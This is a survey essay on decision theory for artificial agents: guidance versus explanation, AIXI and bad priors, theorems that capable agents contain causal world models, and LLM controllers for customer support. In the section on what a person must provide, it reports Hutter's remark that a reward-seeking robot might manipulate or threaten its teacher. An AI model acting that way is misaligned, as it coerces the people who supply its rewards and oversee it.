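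Bermúdez goes further and concludes that the theory can't do any of its tasks, because they depend on each other. In his view, people ought to obey the axioms only because they deliberate with the beliefs and desires that the axioms govern, so a theory that can't guide people gives no grounds for assessing them. Buchak doubts this, since an assessor can criticise someone for setting up a problem badly even though the theory couldn't have helped them set it up. Alternatively, she suggests, overlooking an option may be a fault other than decision-theoretic irrationality. That would defend the theory, but it wouldn't help an engineer whose kitchen robot leaves making toast out of its options.

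In *Decision Theory Without Luminosity*, Isaacs and Levinstein question whether guidance must be limited to what the agent can access. They point out that people are not perfectly reliable at identifying even their own credences, utilities and available acts. They show how a decision theory can guarantee that an agent acts in accordance with facts she is very uncertain about. The bakery robot's fixed rule was a simple case of this, since it relied on a fact about rotten eggs that only the designer knew.

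### Explaining what people do

In *The End of Decision Theory*, Weatherson rejects the idea that decision theory should guide anyone. He thinks its aim is to describe how a certain kind of idealised decider decides, because this helps explain what real people do. In a 2024 talk of the same title, he described this decider as a person with our information and preferences but without our computational limits.

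He warns against imitating such a person, because much of what ideal deciders do makes sense only because they differ from us. For example, a chess player with unlimited computing power can safely enter a complicated position because she sees every line to its end. A club player who copies her will probably lose. The warning also applies to machines, since they have limited time and memory.

Weatherson's ideal decider is still ignorant of whatever the real person doesn't know. So a scientist who uses the theory to explain a cook's behaviour has to include her causal beliefs, and can go wrong by leaving them out. Suppose an observer sees her break a doubtful egg straight into the bowl. He uses the reworked utilities for Shaffer's example and assumes she knows that a rotten egg would ruin the omelet. If her credence that the egg is good is p, the bowl scores 6p, the saucer 3.5 + 1.5p and the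 bin 4 − p. The bowl is best only if

6p ≥ 3.5 + 1.5p, or p ≥ 0.78,

so he concludes that she is at least 78% sure the egg is good. In fact she thinks it is as likely to be rotten as good, but believes that a rotten egg does no harm.

This is an ordinary error in an explanatory model. If he later sees her add an egg that plainly stinks, he can revise his account of her beliefs without abandoning the theory.

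The error is more serious if a machine makes it while learning what somebody wants. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) criticises the assumption, common in AI alignment work, that people can be modelled well as approximately maximising the satisfaction of their preferences. Suppose a kitchen robot relies on this assumption and knows that the cook gives the egg even odds of being rotten. If it also assumes she knows that rotten eggs ruin omelets, it can explain her choice of the bowl only by changing her utilities. The bowl would have to score at least as much as the saucer's 4.25, so a ruined omelet would have to be worth at least 2.5 to her instead of 0. The robot would then take risks with her breakfast that she never wanted. Because it uses its explanation of her choice to guide its own actions, the missing belief does the same damage as any other gap in a specification.

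### Decision theory as a conversation

Gilboa and colleagues suggest using the theory as a framework for a dialogue between a decision maker and a decision theorist. They illustrate it with three imaginary conversations.

A manager wants to assign 12 salespeople to 12 territories as cheaply as possible. There are about 479 million ways to do this, but a decision theorist needs only the 144 costs of sending each person to each territory. An algorithm then finds the best assignment without the manager's help. If she prefers her own idea, the theorist can show her that it is no cheaper.

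An investor wants to buy a share, and a decision theorist has no idea whether its price will rise. The theorist can still work out which probabilities would justify the purchase and ask the investor whether she finds them believable. If they seem too extreme, she may decide not to buy.

The last conversation is about whether Facebook should buy Instagram. The executive isn't sure what he is trying to achieve, can't put probabilities on the scenarios, and complains that something nobody listed always turns up. The theorist offers him other models, in which he could compare the worst cases, use ranges of probabilities, or set aside scenarios and look at similar past decisions.

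Gaps in the specification do little harm in the last two conversations, because part of the purpose of those conversations is to find them. If the theorist tells the cook that using the bowl makes sense only if she is 78% sure of the egg, she can reply that she isn't, but a rotten egg wouldn't spoil anything. He then knows that his table needs more columns. *Change in the Decision Sciences* (Weirich, 2018) describes a similar process in research, where theorists improve a model of rational choice by removing its idealisations.

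Engineers who want to compute a machine's choices from a specification are assuming the salespeople's case, in which someone has already supplied everything the algorithm needs. A machine acting alone in a situation like the other two has nobody to tell it that the table is wrong. It could ask its user, but it would first have to detect that something might be missing.

### Judging a decision from outside

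Someone assessing a decision rule who knows how the world works doesn't need the agent's causal knowledge. In *Success-First Decision Theories*, Greene (2018) compares the decision theorist to an engineer who invents decision rules and a scientist who tests them, as a pharmaceutical researcher tests drugs. He thinks theorists should judge a rule by its results instead of deriving it from axioms.

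He borrows an example from the economist Thomas Schelling. Two people in separate rooms each name "heads" or "tails", and both win a prize if they agree. The standard answer in game theory is to choose at random, which wins half the time. Most people say "heads" and do better. If nine in ten say "heads", a random pair agrees with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. Greene would count this as evidence for the rule "choose what stands out", whether or not anyone can derive it from axioms.

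Greene's experiments are thought experiments, so the tester decides what causes what. To keep an agent's false beliefs from distorting the result, the tester puts her in a situation where they would be true. If a cook believes Shaffer's odd laws, for example, he tests her rule in an imaginary kitchen where those laws hold. He therefore has to know what she believes about causes, but her beliefs don't have to be true of the real world. To judge her beliefs as well as her rule, he would test her in an ordinary kitchen.

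The blog post *Separating the whack from the chaff in critiques of decision theory* (2025) describes a more practical use for such a standard. Researchers can treat the idealised agent's performance as an upper bound and use it to measure how much a chart, an explanation or someone else's advice helps people make a decision. With Shaffer's original utilities and even odds, an ideal cook averages 3.5 if she knows nothing more about the egg and 5.5 if she knows its state. If real cooks average 3.5 without a date stamped on the egg and 4.5 with one, the stamp gives them half the possible benefit. Only the researchers need the correct table for this calculation.

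Clifton and a co-author argue that principles requiring a decision procedure to "perform well" provide little guidance for action. Telling an agent to use whichever rule does best in its surroundings is like telling a bettor to back the winning horse. An assessor can apply such a principle afterwards, and a designer can apply it in advance if she knows the agent's surroundings well enough.

### Understanding the machine

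Some researchers who study embedded agents also deny that they are writing instructions for building agents. Rob Bensinger worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the organisation behind much of this research. In *Comment on decision theory*, he says its researchers were interested in counterfactuals and similar puzzles because these exposed gaps in the current understanding of good reasoning, not because they aimed to make sure that advanced AI systems are "decision-theoretic".

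He compares this work to the theory of gravity. Designing a rocket doesn't look much like discovering the inverse square law, but engineers who know the law can plan ahead instead of relying on trial and error. Similarly, evolution needed no theory of probability to produce humans who reason about probabilities, but an engineer working without one would be "flying blind", unable to predict which designs were promising or find the cause when one went wrong.

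Bensinger also quotes Nate Soares, who describes the AI problem as finding an input that makes a function's output large. The input is the machine's next action, and the output is how good the universe would be if the machine took it. Soares wants a decision theory to determine the right interpretation of that "if". For this purpose, an incomplete theory is a reason to do more research, and a counterexample such as the five-and-ten problem is a useful result.

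This account is in some tension with the abstract of *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, in which Soares and Fallenstein look for an idealised procedure "suitable for approximation by artificial systems". The two aims are compatible if engineers use the ideal to understand their designs without coding it directly. But artificial systems are still meant to approximate the procedure, and if it doesn't specify what "if I took the 10" means, nobody can say how closely a machine approximates it.

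Dai wants his research to help him learn about the nature of rationality, understand how flawed decision procedures could make an AI unsafe, and make progress on puzzles such as free will. He doesn't expect it to produce a correct theory for programmers to build in, or a proof that some machine's reasoning has no flaws. Since any theory that people devise may have a weakness that other agents can exploit, he thinks a very capable AI must be able to find and correct such flaws itself.

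Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* likewise argues that people can delegate the understanding of decision theory to an AI. It starts from a similar proposal about values, in which the utility of a world is how good a person would judge it to be after idealised reflection. But a machine has to use some decision rule while it looks for a better one, and that rule affects which changes it will make. Soares and Fallenstein's causal agent, for example, would not have fixed its own vulnerability to blackmail.

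### Acts, policies and agents

Wyeth thinks much of the argument about decision theories comes from treating three subjects as one. Action theory is about the best act, and treats the decision maker as separate from the rest of the world. Policy theory is about the best policy when others may know that policy. Agent theory is about the best thing to build, including the program and the hardware it runs on. He places Russell's bounded optimality in agent theory.

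For the kitchen robot, action theory covers whether to break this egg into the bowl. Policy theory covers whether the robot should have a rule of never inspecting eggs, given that a supplier who learned of the rule might send it old ones. Agent theory covers whether the robot should have a better smell sensor or a faster processor. To apply action theory, the designer must know what a rotten egg does to an omelet. For policy theory she must also know how suppliers behave, and for agent theory she must know how the robot's parts work as well.

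Wyeth says that action theory is more useful to people, who can't rewire their brains, while agent theory is more concerned with building AI. He still recommends starting with the classical theory's simplifying assumptions and correcting them where necessary, because they hold well enough in most situations and have produced working methods. Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, is based on action theory. He knows of no industrial applications of policy theory, and he doubts that agent theory has a general solution. The best thing to build might even be something unintelligent, such as a boat if a flood is coming.

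In *What makes a theory of intelligence useful*, Wyeth adds that it should be clear how a machine could interact with the world to learn whatever the theory leaves unspecified. His example is Bayesian probability. People often have trouble choosing their initial credences, but those who start with different ones tend to converge quickly as evidence comes in. By this standard, an engineer can leave part of the specification open if the machine has a way to learn it from experience.

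## Whether causal knowledge must be supplied or can be learned

When a machine built on decision theory works, Shaffer credits the causal knowledge that its programmers put in by hand. Even if the machine needs this knowledge, he could be wrong that a person has to supply it. Many children, for example, learn that glasses break when dropped by dropping one. If machines can learn the same way, a programmer could leave the outcome cells of the decision matrix empty for the machine to fill in from experience.

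Several mathematical results since 2024 show that an agent must have something like a causal model to do well in a wide enough range of situations. How much of that model an agent can learn depends on what it needs before it can start learning. Hutter's AIXI is the extreme case, because it begins with no information about the particular world it is in.

### A learner that considers every computable world

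Decision theory formally solves the problem of rational action for an agent that knows the true probabilities of its environment, writes Hutter, in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*. AIXI is his proposal for an agent that doesn't know them. It treats every computer program that could be producing its observations and rewards as a hypothesis about its world. In each cycle k it performs an act aₖ and then receives an observation oₖ and a reward rₖ. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, gives the rule in one line:

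aₖ = argmax over aₖ of Σ … max over aₘ of Σ [rₖ + … + rₘ] · Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)).

Here m is the last cycle of the agent's life. The last sum runs over every program q that would respond to the acts a₁ to aₘ with exactly the given observations and rewards, and ℓ(q) is the length of q in bits. The other sums run over the possible observations and rewards in each cycle. They alternate with the maximisations because the agent will know more when it makes its later choices, as in the backwards calculation for a Markov decision process.

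The factor 2^(−ℓ(q)) is the prior. Each extra bit halves a program's weight, so simpler worlds start with more credence, but no computable world starts with zero. AIXI learns by discarding programs that conflict with what it has seen. Suppose a kitchen with ordinary laws takes a program of 1,000 bits, a kitchen with Shaffer's odd laws takes 1,003, and these are the only candidates. AIXI then begins with a credence of 8/9 in the ordinary laws. If it sees one rotten egg ruin an omelet, it discards the odd laws. Nobody has to tell it what rotten eggs do, or even that the question matters. AIXI is also never unaware of a computable possibility, such as a kitchen with hard-boiled eggs, because its full set of hypotheses includes them all.

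Hutter therefore claims that AIXI is complete and not a "partial specification". He contrasts it with Bayesian statistics, which leaves the choice of prior open.

No computer can apply AIXI's rule exactly, because it would have to know which of infinitely many programs produce a given sequence, and some of those programs run forever without giving any sign that they will never stop. AIXI is only limit-computable, which means that a machine could produce a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right act, but nobody could tell when it had settled. A version with limits on time and program length is computable but still far too slow to be practical. In 2011 researchers published a much cruder approximation that learned tic-tac-toe, a simple form of poker and Pacman by trial and error, without being told the rules. This is good evidence that a program can learn what its acts do in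 a small world where it can start again after losing.

### A prior that prevents learning

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. For AIXI, the choice of a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program, determines the language. On a different machine, the odd kitchen might take 1,000 bits and the ordinary one 1,003, which would swap their weights. This hardly matters for a program that only predicts. If a deterministic program generates the sequence, changing the machine changes the predictor's total number of mistakes by at most a constant.

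AIXI has no such guarantee. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves this by constructing a "dogmatic prior". The construction starts with any computable policy, which for a kitchen robot could be to throw every egg away without looking at it. The prior assigns most of its credence to a world that behaves normally while the agent follows this policy but gives no reward ever again once it deviates. The remaining credence goes to an ordinary mixture of all computable worlds. While the robot throws eggs away, both hypotheses predict the same observations, so its experience never changes its credence in the punishment.

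With rewards between 0 and 1, that credence is 1/(1 + ε), where ε is a small number that the designer of the prior chooses. Departing from the policy then has an expected value of at most ε/(1 + ε). If ε is 0.1, the robot's credence in the punishment is 0.91, and it expects to earn at most 0.09 from breaking an egg. The robot will therefore throw away every egg it gets if doing so earns 0.3 on average, even if breaking them would earn 0.9.

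A small change in the machine can produce this strange prior. Leike and Hutter calculate that programs for the original machine need at most four extra bits to run on the dogmatic one when ε is 0.1. They call such machines unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. Requiring a machine to be easy to translate into some reference machine doesn't solve the problem, because we would still have to choose the reference machine.

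AIXI learns to predict the results of the acts it takes, but it generally doesn't learn what would have followed from the acts it avoids. Those are the deliberative counterfactuals that Shaffer said an agent must know. The same problem can affect any Bayesian agent that learns only by acting on its current beliefs. Meulemans and colleagues mention Thompson sampling as a partial remedy. An agent using it picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by credence, and acts for a while as if that hypothesis were true. The robot would then break an egg fairly soon, because it would act on the ordinary mixture one time in eleven.

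Exploration carries its own risks. Leike and Hutter point out that one learner with a guarantee of eventual success must try acts that it has good reason to consider extremely harmful or dangerous. Some worlds also contain traps, which are low-reward regions that the agent can never leave. A learner could meet the guarantee by falling into a trap, since it would soon be doing as well as any agent can there. This problem largely disappears in Markov decision processes where the agent can always recover from its mistakes. There, a Bayesian agent that looks far enough ahead learns to act optimally. Hutter compares an AIXI robot to a young animal that needs nurturing in a safe place, and says that without a teacher it would run out of battery.

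### What robust behaviour implies

AIXI would learn a model of its world if anyone could run it, but another design might not need one. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) examines this possibility for agents that must cope with change. The agent observes part of its environment, makes a decision and receives a utility. The environment then shifts, which the paper represents as an intervention on one or more of its variables. The agent is told what the shift is but cannot practise under the new conditions. The agent's regret is how far its expected utility falls short of the best possible.

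They prove that if an agent's regret is at most δ under every shift in a large set, its decisions determine an approximate causal model of everything that influences its utility. When δ is small, the errors in the model's probabilities grow at most linearly with δ, and when δ is zero, the model is exact.

The proof finds the points at which the agent changes its mind. Imagine a robot that must keep or discard an egg without examining it. It scores 1 for keeping a good egg or discarding a rotten one, and 0 otherwise. An investigator tells the robot that someone will swap the egg for a rotten one with probability m. If eggs are normally rotten with probability p, this one is rotten with probability m + (1 − m)p, and the robot should switch from keeping to discarding when that passes one half. If it switches at m = 0.375, p must be 0.2, because

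0.375 + 0.625 × 0.2 = 0.5.

The investigator now adds that the eggs have spent a night in a warm room, and the robot's switching point moves to m = 1/6. That corresponds to p = 0.4, so the robot's decisions reflect that warmth doubles the chance of rot. If the investigator says instead that someone has sprayed the eggs with a bad smell, the switching point should stay at m = 0.375, because rot causes bad smells and not the other way round. A robot that treated the smell as a cause of rot would throw away good eggs.

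Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has had a treatment that cures some diseases and has side effects. She can't experiment on the patients to find out what has changed, so to keep making good decisions, she has to know how the treatment affects the diseases and how the diseases produce symptoms.

The theorem requires that the best decision depend on the state of the environment and that the shifts reach every relevant variable. It also fails in some finely tuned environments. For instance, a cause that changes the spread of the results but not their average makes no difference to an agent that maximises expected utility, so the agent's decisions can't reveal that cause.

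Richens and Everitt also assume that the utility function is known and that the decision doesn't affect the environment, and these two conditions matter more for Shaffer's argument. Savage's omelet meets them only because his table already gives a utility for breaking a rotten egg into the bowl. The theorem would therefore recover what makes eggs rot but take as given what a rotten egg does to an omelet, which is the knowledge Shaffer said was missing. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) close this gap in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* by proving a similar result for agents whose acts change their surroundings, such as a factory robot that uses tools and transforms products.

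The proofs concern the information in an agent's policy, not where it came from, even though both titles contain the word "learn". The theorems would still hold if a programmer had typed in the whole causal model. They support Shaffer's claim that a robust agent needs causal knowledge, but leave open whether a person must supply it. Richens and Everitt point out that an agent can't learn a causal model that its training data don't identify. More records of the same kind, for instance, would not help the man at the bar find out whether the drink causes smoking.

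There is also evidence that programs learn such structure without being given it. Richens and Everitt cite work on a model that developed an internal representation of the board while learning to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. When researchers altered that representation, the model's predictions changed to match, even for positions unlike any in its training.

### Reading a model off an agent's choices

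An agent may also need a model when the world stays the same and only its goals vary. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider a world with finitely many states, all visible to the agent, and transition probabilities that never change. The agent can get from any state to any other. Its goals are sequences of up to n steps, such as going to a place and then doing something there, or a choice between such sequences. For every goal, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. They prove that its policy then fixes every transition probability P with an error of at most

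√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

An investigator can extract the probabilities by giving the agent either-or goals. Suppose a kitchen robot has to crack 100 eggs and must commit beforehand to one of two results, "at most k yolks survive" or "more than k survive". If each yolk survives with probability 0.7, a good robot will choose "more than k" for every k below 70 and "at most k" from there on. By varying k and finding where the choice switches, the investigator can estimate the probability at about 0.7 without looking inside the robot. The agent doesn't have to be very good. In this example, even if it succeeds only half as often as the best possible agent, the error in the estimate is at most 0.09.

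Richens and colleagues also trained agents in a random world with 20 states and 5 acts. These agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. The recovered probabilities were still close to the true ones on average, and they became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

Short-sighted agents are an exception. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent can be optimal for every goal that concerns only the next step while its choices reveal nothing about the size of the transition probabilities. The agent only needs to pick the act most likely to work, whether that act's chance of success is 0.9 or 0.2. This result is compatible with many of the heuristics that Gigerenzer and Shaffer favour. The bakery robot that sorts eggs by smell has no later steps to plan, so it can do well with a fixed rule.

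The *as if* beliefs that Savage derived from consistent preferences can be completely wrong. A cook who is convinced of the odd laws can satisfy all of Savage's axioms. Richens and colleagues assume success instead of consistent preferences, and since an agent can't succeed at many long tasks by acting on false beliefs, they recover the world's actual probabilities. They claim only that the agent's policy contains this information, not that the agent consults a model when it plans. We would have to measure whether a given agent, such as one built on a language model, is competent enough for the theorem to apply.

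### How accurate the model has to be

Richens and colleagues require a minimum level of success on every goal, from an agent that never randomises. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, allows random choices and requires only that regret be low on average. He uses the same kind of either-or bet, with n attempts in each, and shows that the average error in the recovered probabilities is at most

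t/√n + (average regret)/c,

plus a term of order 1/n. The constants are t = √((1 + 2γ)/(1 − 2γ)) and c = 4γ/(1 + 2γ), where γ is a margin between 0 and ½ that separates clear bets from close ones. On a clear bet, the wrong choice costs a lot, so an agent with low regret rarely makes it. Bets near the switching point are nearly even, and a mistake there costs little and reveals little. Their number grows only with √n, so they matter less as n increases.

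With γ = 1/4, t is about 1.73 and c about 0.67. If the average regret is 0.02, the bound is

1.73/10 + 0.02/0.67 ≈ 0.20

for n = 100, and about 0.05 for n = 10,000. An error of 0.20 could easily change a decision. With the yolks, it could mean believing that half of them survive when 70% do. The regret term contributes 0.03 however large n is, so with this margin, further attempts beyond 10,000 would do little to tighten the bound.

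Even an average error of 0.05 can be poor in a world with many states. The probabilities of the possible next states add up to one, so in a world with 20 states they average 0.05, and a model that gave every transition a probability of zero would also have an average error of 0.05. Nayebi also gives a tighter bound for worlds where most transitions are nearly certain or nearly impossible, but the regret term is the same. A low average can also hide one large error about an act that the agent rarely needs.

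Nayebi states that the model recovered by his proof gives only the probability of the next state given the agent's choice. He has to assume that making a choice amounts to an intervention. This assumption is reasonable if nothing hidden influences both the choice and its result. It would fail for the man at the bar if he learned from his own past evenings, because his personality is a hidden influence on both.

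The other limit is that the model doesn't determine the answers to counterfactual questions that compare two acts on the same occasion. Someone who knows how often smokers and quitters live to 65 still can't tell whether a particular smoker who died younger would have lived to 65 if he had quit. The expected-utility rule doesn't require such comparisons, because it uses only the average result of each act taken separately. The deliberative counterfactuals in Shaffer's formula also concern one act at a time, so an agent that has learned the probabilities P(o | do(a)) has what it needs to choose, though it would need more to judge afterwards whether its act had made the difference.

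### Learning from what others did

A machine could learn from records of other agents instead of running its own experiments, but hidden influences on those agents become a serious problem. *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (Ghosh, Paleja and Campbell, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car that learns to accelerate when the car beside it moves. In the recordings, both cars were responding to a green light. If the recorded drivers always do the same thing in the same situation, no number of recordings can show whether they were responding to the light or to the car beside them.

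Ghosh and colleagues varied how often the demonstrators acted at random. Programs that learned from more random demonstrations were better at predicting the effects of unfamiliar behaviour. The researchers also tested whether giving the learner a causal graph extracted from the data helped. Across 1,240 trained models, better graphs went with better predictions, but only because more varied behaviour improved both. For a fixed amount of randomness, the correlation vanished, and a learner with no graph did as well as one with a graph. A graph did help when the learner could see only part of the situation or had to cope with a new layout, and a corrupted graph was worse than none.

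These results come from small coordination games, but they count against the idea that a programmer has to write down the causal structure. The programmer did have to provide variety in the acts. This does little harm in a game, but drivers who accelerated at random would be dangerous.

### Finding out which laws hold

Shaffer's cook has a further difficulty if the laws can change without anyone telling her, because the eggs look the same in both kitchens. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) describes a small world with this structure. An agent walks down a corridor to a fork and has to reach either the upper or the lower end. In some episodes the "up" and "down" controls work normally, and in others they are swapped. The agent can see its position and its goal but not whether the controls are swapped. Without memory, it can only guess, which succeeds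 half the time.

They prove that an agent that does nearly as well as possible under both sets of laws must have different memories at the fork in the two cases. If its acts depend only on its goal and memory, and it chooses the right control at least 90% of the time in each case, then someone who could read its memory could tell, at least 90% of the time, which laws held.

The table gives averages over eight training runs. The third column shows how often a simple classifier could identify the laws from the agent's internal state after the agent had tried one arm and returned to the fork. The last column shows how often a program that read the internal state mispredicted the next position at the fork. The figure in brackets is the error rate from always guessing the most common position.

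| Agent | Reached the goal | Laws identified after a try | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 19% | 50% | 28% (28%) |
| Remembers last three steps | 88% | 97% | 33% (47%) |
| Learned memory of positions | 75% | 97% | 17% (46%) |
| Learned memory of positions and acts | 78% | 100% | 28% (48%) |
| No memory, told the laws | 100% | not tested | 0% (50%) |

The agent with no memory did worse than guessing because it often failed to choose a path at the fork before time ran out. The agents with memory learned the laws themselves, but none did as well as the agent that was told them. Missing knowledge explains only part of that gap. An agent with a learned memory reached the goal only 78% of the time even when it was told the laws, so learned memories seem to have been hard to train.

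When they first reached the fork, none of the agents that had to infer the laws could tell which ones held, because the corridor contained no clues. They had to try an arm to find out. Each step carried a penalty of 0.01, and an agent that had gone the wrong way could turn back.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem of Richens and colleagues to agents that randomise and can't see the whole state. Nayebi shows that when an agent can't see the whole state, bets at even odds can reveal only whether a probability is above or below one half. To measure the probability, an investigator has to ask the agent to choose between betting on the event and entering lotteries with known odds.

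A designer can also build the search for the right laws into the specification. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2026), in *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs*, start from a partially observable Markov decision process whose variables are linked by causes. They represent each possible change in conditions as an intervention, and the agent keeps a joint credence over the hidden state and the intervention in force. Their example is a delivery rover that moves from a mild city to somewhere with different friction and visibility. Suppose its wheels slip on 10% of moves in normal conditions and 60% on ice, and its credence in ice is 0.2. After one slip, that credence rises to

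(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.6,

and after a second slip to 0.9. The rover can then slow down, or first make a short test move if the information is worth the delay.

Ceriscioli and Mohan prove that the value of the best plan remains a piecewise linear and convex function of these credences. Standard planning methods for partially observable problems rely on that property, so they still apply. But the rover considers only the changes on its list. If the list contains ice and fog but not a flat tyre, the rover will attribute the effects of a flat tyre to ice.

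### What a person still has to provide

Even the most ambitious designs for a learning agent start with a set of possible acts and a set of possible observations. Hutter's claim that AIXI is completely defined applies only after someone has chosen both sets. The theorems don't evaluate that choice, because they measure regret against the best policy available with the listed acts. A kitchen robot could therefore have zero regret even if making toast isn't one of its options.

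The designer also chooses the tasks, which determine what the agent has to learn. Nayebi notes that no theorem can guarantee that an agent will distinguish situations that its goals never test. For example, a robot that has only made omelets from fresh eggs may not know how a rotten egg would affect the result.

AIXI also needs a reward, which it receives from outside with each observation. Dai objected to this in 2002. An accurate model of the kitchen would be as useful to a robot rewarded for ruining breakfast as to one rewarded for making it. Hutter suggests that a teacher could supply some of the reward, but he also says such a robot might manipulate or threaten the teacher.

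Finally, a machine can learn by trial only if it can survive its errors. Both Richens and colleagues and Nayebi assume that the agent can get from any state to any other, but a robot that has burned down a house can't return to the state before the fire. Even a competent agent may not have learned about rare disasters. For an event with a probability of 0.001 and goals about 100 steps deep, the error bound of Richens and colleagues is about 0.0045. This is larger than the event's probability, so an optimal agent's choices don't rule out that it treats the event as impossible.

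A robot usually can't learn by trial how likely an act is to destroy it. To be 95% confident that the risk is below one in 1,000 per attempt, it would have to survive about 3,000 attempts. If the risk were exactly one in 1,000, it would have a 95% chance of being destroyed before it finished. The robot therefore has to get its causal knowledge of such acts from a person, a good simulation or the records of robots that were destroyed.

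## Whether today's agents decide better with an explicit specification

Most software agents now in use run on language models, programs that learned from huge amounts of text and choose each step by generating words. Nobody writes a decision matrix for them. They have learned a lot about cause and effect from human writing, so a kitchen robot could use one to predict what a rotten egg would do to an omelet. The theorems about capable agents also imply that an agent that does well at enough different tasks must contain a model of its world. If such an agent also chose well, a programmer would gain nothing by listing its acts, states and utilities. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 suggest that writing the list can still help a great deal in some jobs and hardly at all in others.

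### Solving recurring decisions in advance

Vatsa and Eiers (2026), in *Solving the Recurring Decisions of LLM Agents*, studied routine jobs such as helping customers with faulty phones. After 1,721 practice conversations, their agents were still writing messages they had never written before, but the facts that mattered to the next decision had appeared in only 69 combinations, and the last 179 conversations added no new ones. An agent that relies on a language model works out each of these decisions by calling the model again, even when the same decision has come up before.

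Their alternative has four steps. First, simple rules turn each logged conversation into a series of states. Second, a program counts how often each outcome followed each move and calculates what each move cost. Third, a standard algorithm solves the resulting Markov decision process for the policy with the lowest expected cost. Fourth, a controller carries out that policy by sending prewritten messages and account commands, and calls the language model only when the state doesn't determine what to send. Vatsa and Eiers call a model run this way a Bellman language model, after Richard Bellman, whose equation gives the best move in each state.

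In their worked example, a customer can't send picture messages. One or more of three faults could be the cause, and each has a check that both finds and fixes it. The probabilities come from eight past customers.

| Check | Customers with the fault | Turns the check takes | Probability per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the customer abroad with roaming off? | 6 of 8 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Is the phone in airplane mode? | 4 of 8 | 1 | 0.5 |
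| Is the phone set to 2G only? | 4 of 8 | 2 | 0.25 |

The policy is to make the checks in order of probability per turn. A conversation ends when the customer's last fault is gone. The four customers with the 2G fault therefore need all three checks, at four turns each. Three customers have only the roaming fault and need one turn each, and the remaining customer needs two. The total is

4 × 4 + 3 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 21 turns.

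The other five orders take between 22 and 30. Sorting by probability per turn is guaranteed to give the best order only when there is a single fault to find, but it works here too.

The full task has 14 checks, which a troubleshooting guide sorts into three stages. Language models play the customers. Vatsa and Eiers built three controllers, each correcting weaknesses in the one before, and tested each on 114 new tasks. These results are for the third controller. Qwen3.8-27B is a fairly small model that anyone can download, and Claude Opus 5.5 is a much stronger one from Anthropic.

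| Agent | Tasks solved, out of 114 | Model calls per conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen alone | 33 (29%) | 20.9 |
| Qwen with the controller | 109 (96%) | 1.5 |
| Opus alone | 110 (96%) | 16.9 |
| Opus with the controller | 112 (98%) | 0.25 |

The controller cut Qwen's calls by 93% and Opus's by about 98%. For Opus, the cost of a conversation fell from 49 cents to about one cent. The second controller, running without a model, solved 90 of its 114 tasks, or 79%.

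The controller could also handle faults missing from its training data. Its counts gave these faults a probability of zero, which would have permanently ruled them out in Pathfinder. But the list of checks came from the troubleshooting guide, so the controller still checked for these faults, but last. Qwen alone succeeded in all three attempts on 40% of 60 such tasks, compared with 93% for Qwen with the controller.

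### Where the gain came from

The calculated order of the checks had little effect on these results. With the second controller, Qwen solved 102 tasks using the calculated order, 103 using the order in the guide and 97 using a random order. Without the controller it solved 31, mostly because it handed customers to a human before trying every check. The controller helped by keeping a complete list of acts, recording which ones had been tried and blocking early hand-offs.

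Qwen also improved when it received the policy as text. A checklist in its instructions raised its score from 31 to 69, and adding the exact wording of every message raised it to 99. But each conversation still required about 20 model calls.

Probabilities and costs mattered more in a test where the agent had to order stock without knowing future demand or delivery times. On 60 randomly drawn problems, a solved policy with no language model scored 0.598, while Opus, using the best published strategy, scored 0.560. On the full set, better forecasts and a better way of using them to choose orders contributed about equally to the solved policy's advantage over a standard ordering rule.

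In other jobs the specification added little. Vatsa and Eiers tried the method on bug reports for SymPy, a mathematics library, where the hard part is writing the repair. The state determined what to do in only 15–22% of the agent's turns. With the controller, Qwen succeeded in 19 of 63 attempts, compared with 14 on its own, a difference that could easily be chance. A rule that stopped the agent at its first passing test also produced 19 successes. The method brought no gain on two sets of retail customer-service tasks either.

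### A coding task with known probabilities

In the phone tasks, nobody could measure how good each of the model's decisions was, so Vatsa and Eiers also used a simulated coding task whose true probabilities they knew, which let them score every decision exactly. The task has 46 states, and each move takes minutes of work. They gave Claude Opus 5.5 a one-page description of the task and asked it to estimate the probabilities of each move's outcomes in one pass. They solved the problem once with these estimates and once with the true probabilities. They also asked Claude models to choose the moves directly.

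| How the moves were chosen | Average minutes per task |
|---|---|
| Opus 5.5, by quick judgement | 32.96 |
| Opus 5, after reasoning about what each move would reveal | 32.21 |
| Solver, with Opus 5.5's probabilities | 29.94 |
| Solver, with the true probabilities | 29.94 |

So Opus 5.5 could supply the numbers for a better policy than the one it followed. Its quick choices matched those of the solver with the true probabilities in only 54% of states, and its reasoned choices in 59%.

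Rough estimates can be good enough because a wrong probability does harm only if it changes the decision. In another of the paper's examples, a software test fails at Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, because either a recent change has broken something or the test is unreliable. Ignoring a real fault wastes two hours of a developer's time, undoing a harmless change wastes one hour, and asking a person takes a quarter of an hour. If b is the probability of a real fault, the expected time lost is 2b hours for ignoring the failure, 1 − b for undoing the change and 0.25 for asking. Ignoring the failure is best when b is below 0.125, undoing the change is best when b is above 0.75, and asking is best in between. An agent that estimates b at 0.3 when it should be 0.5 still makes the right choice, which is to ask.

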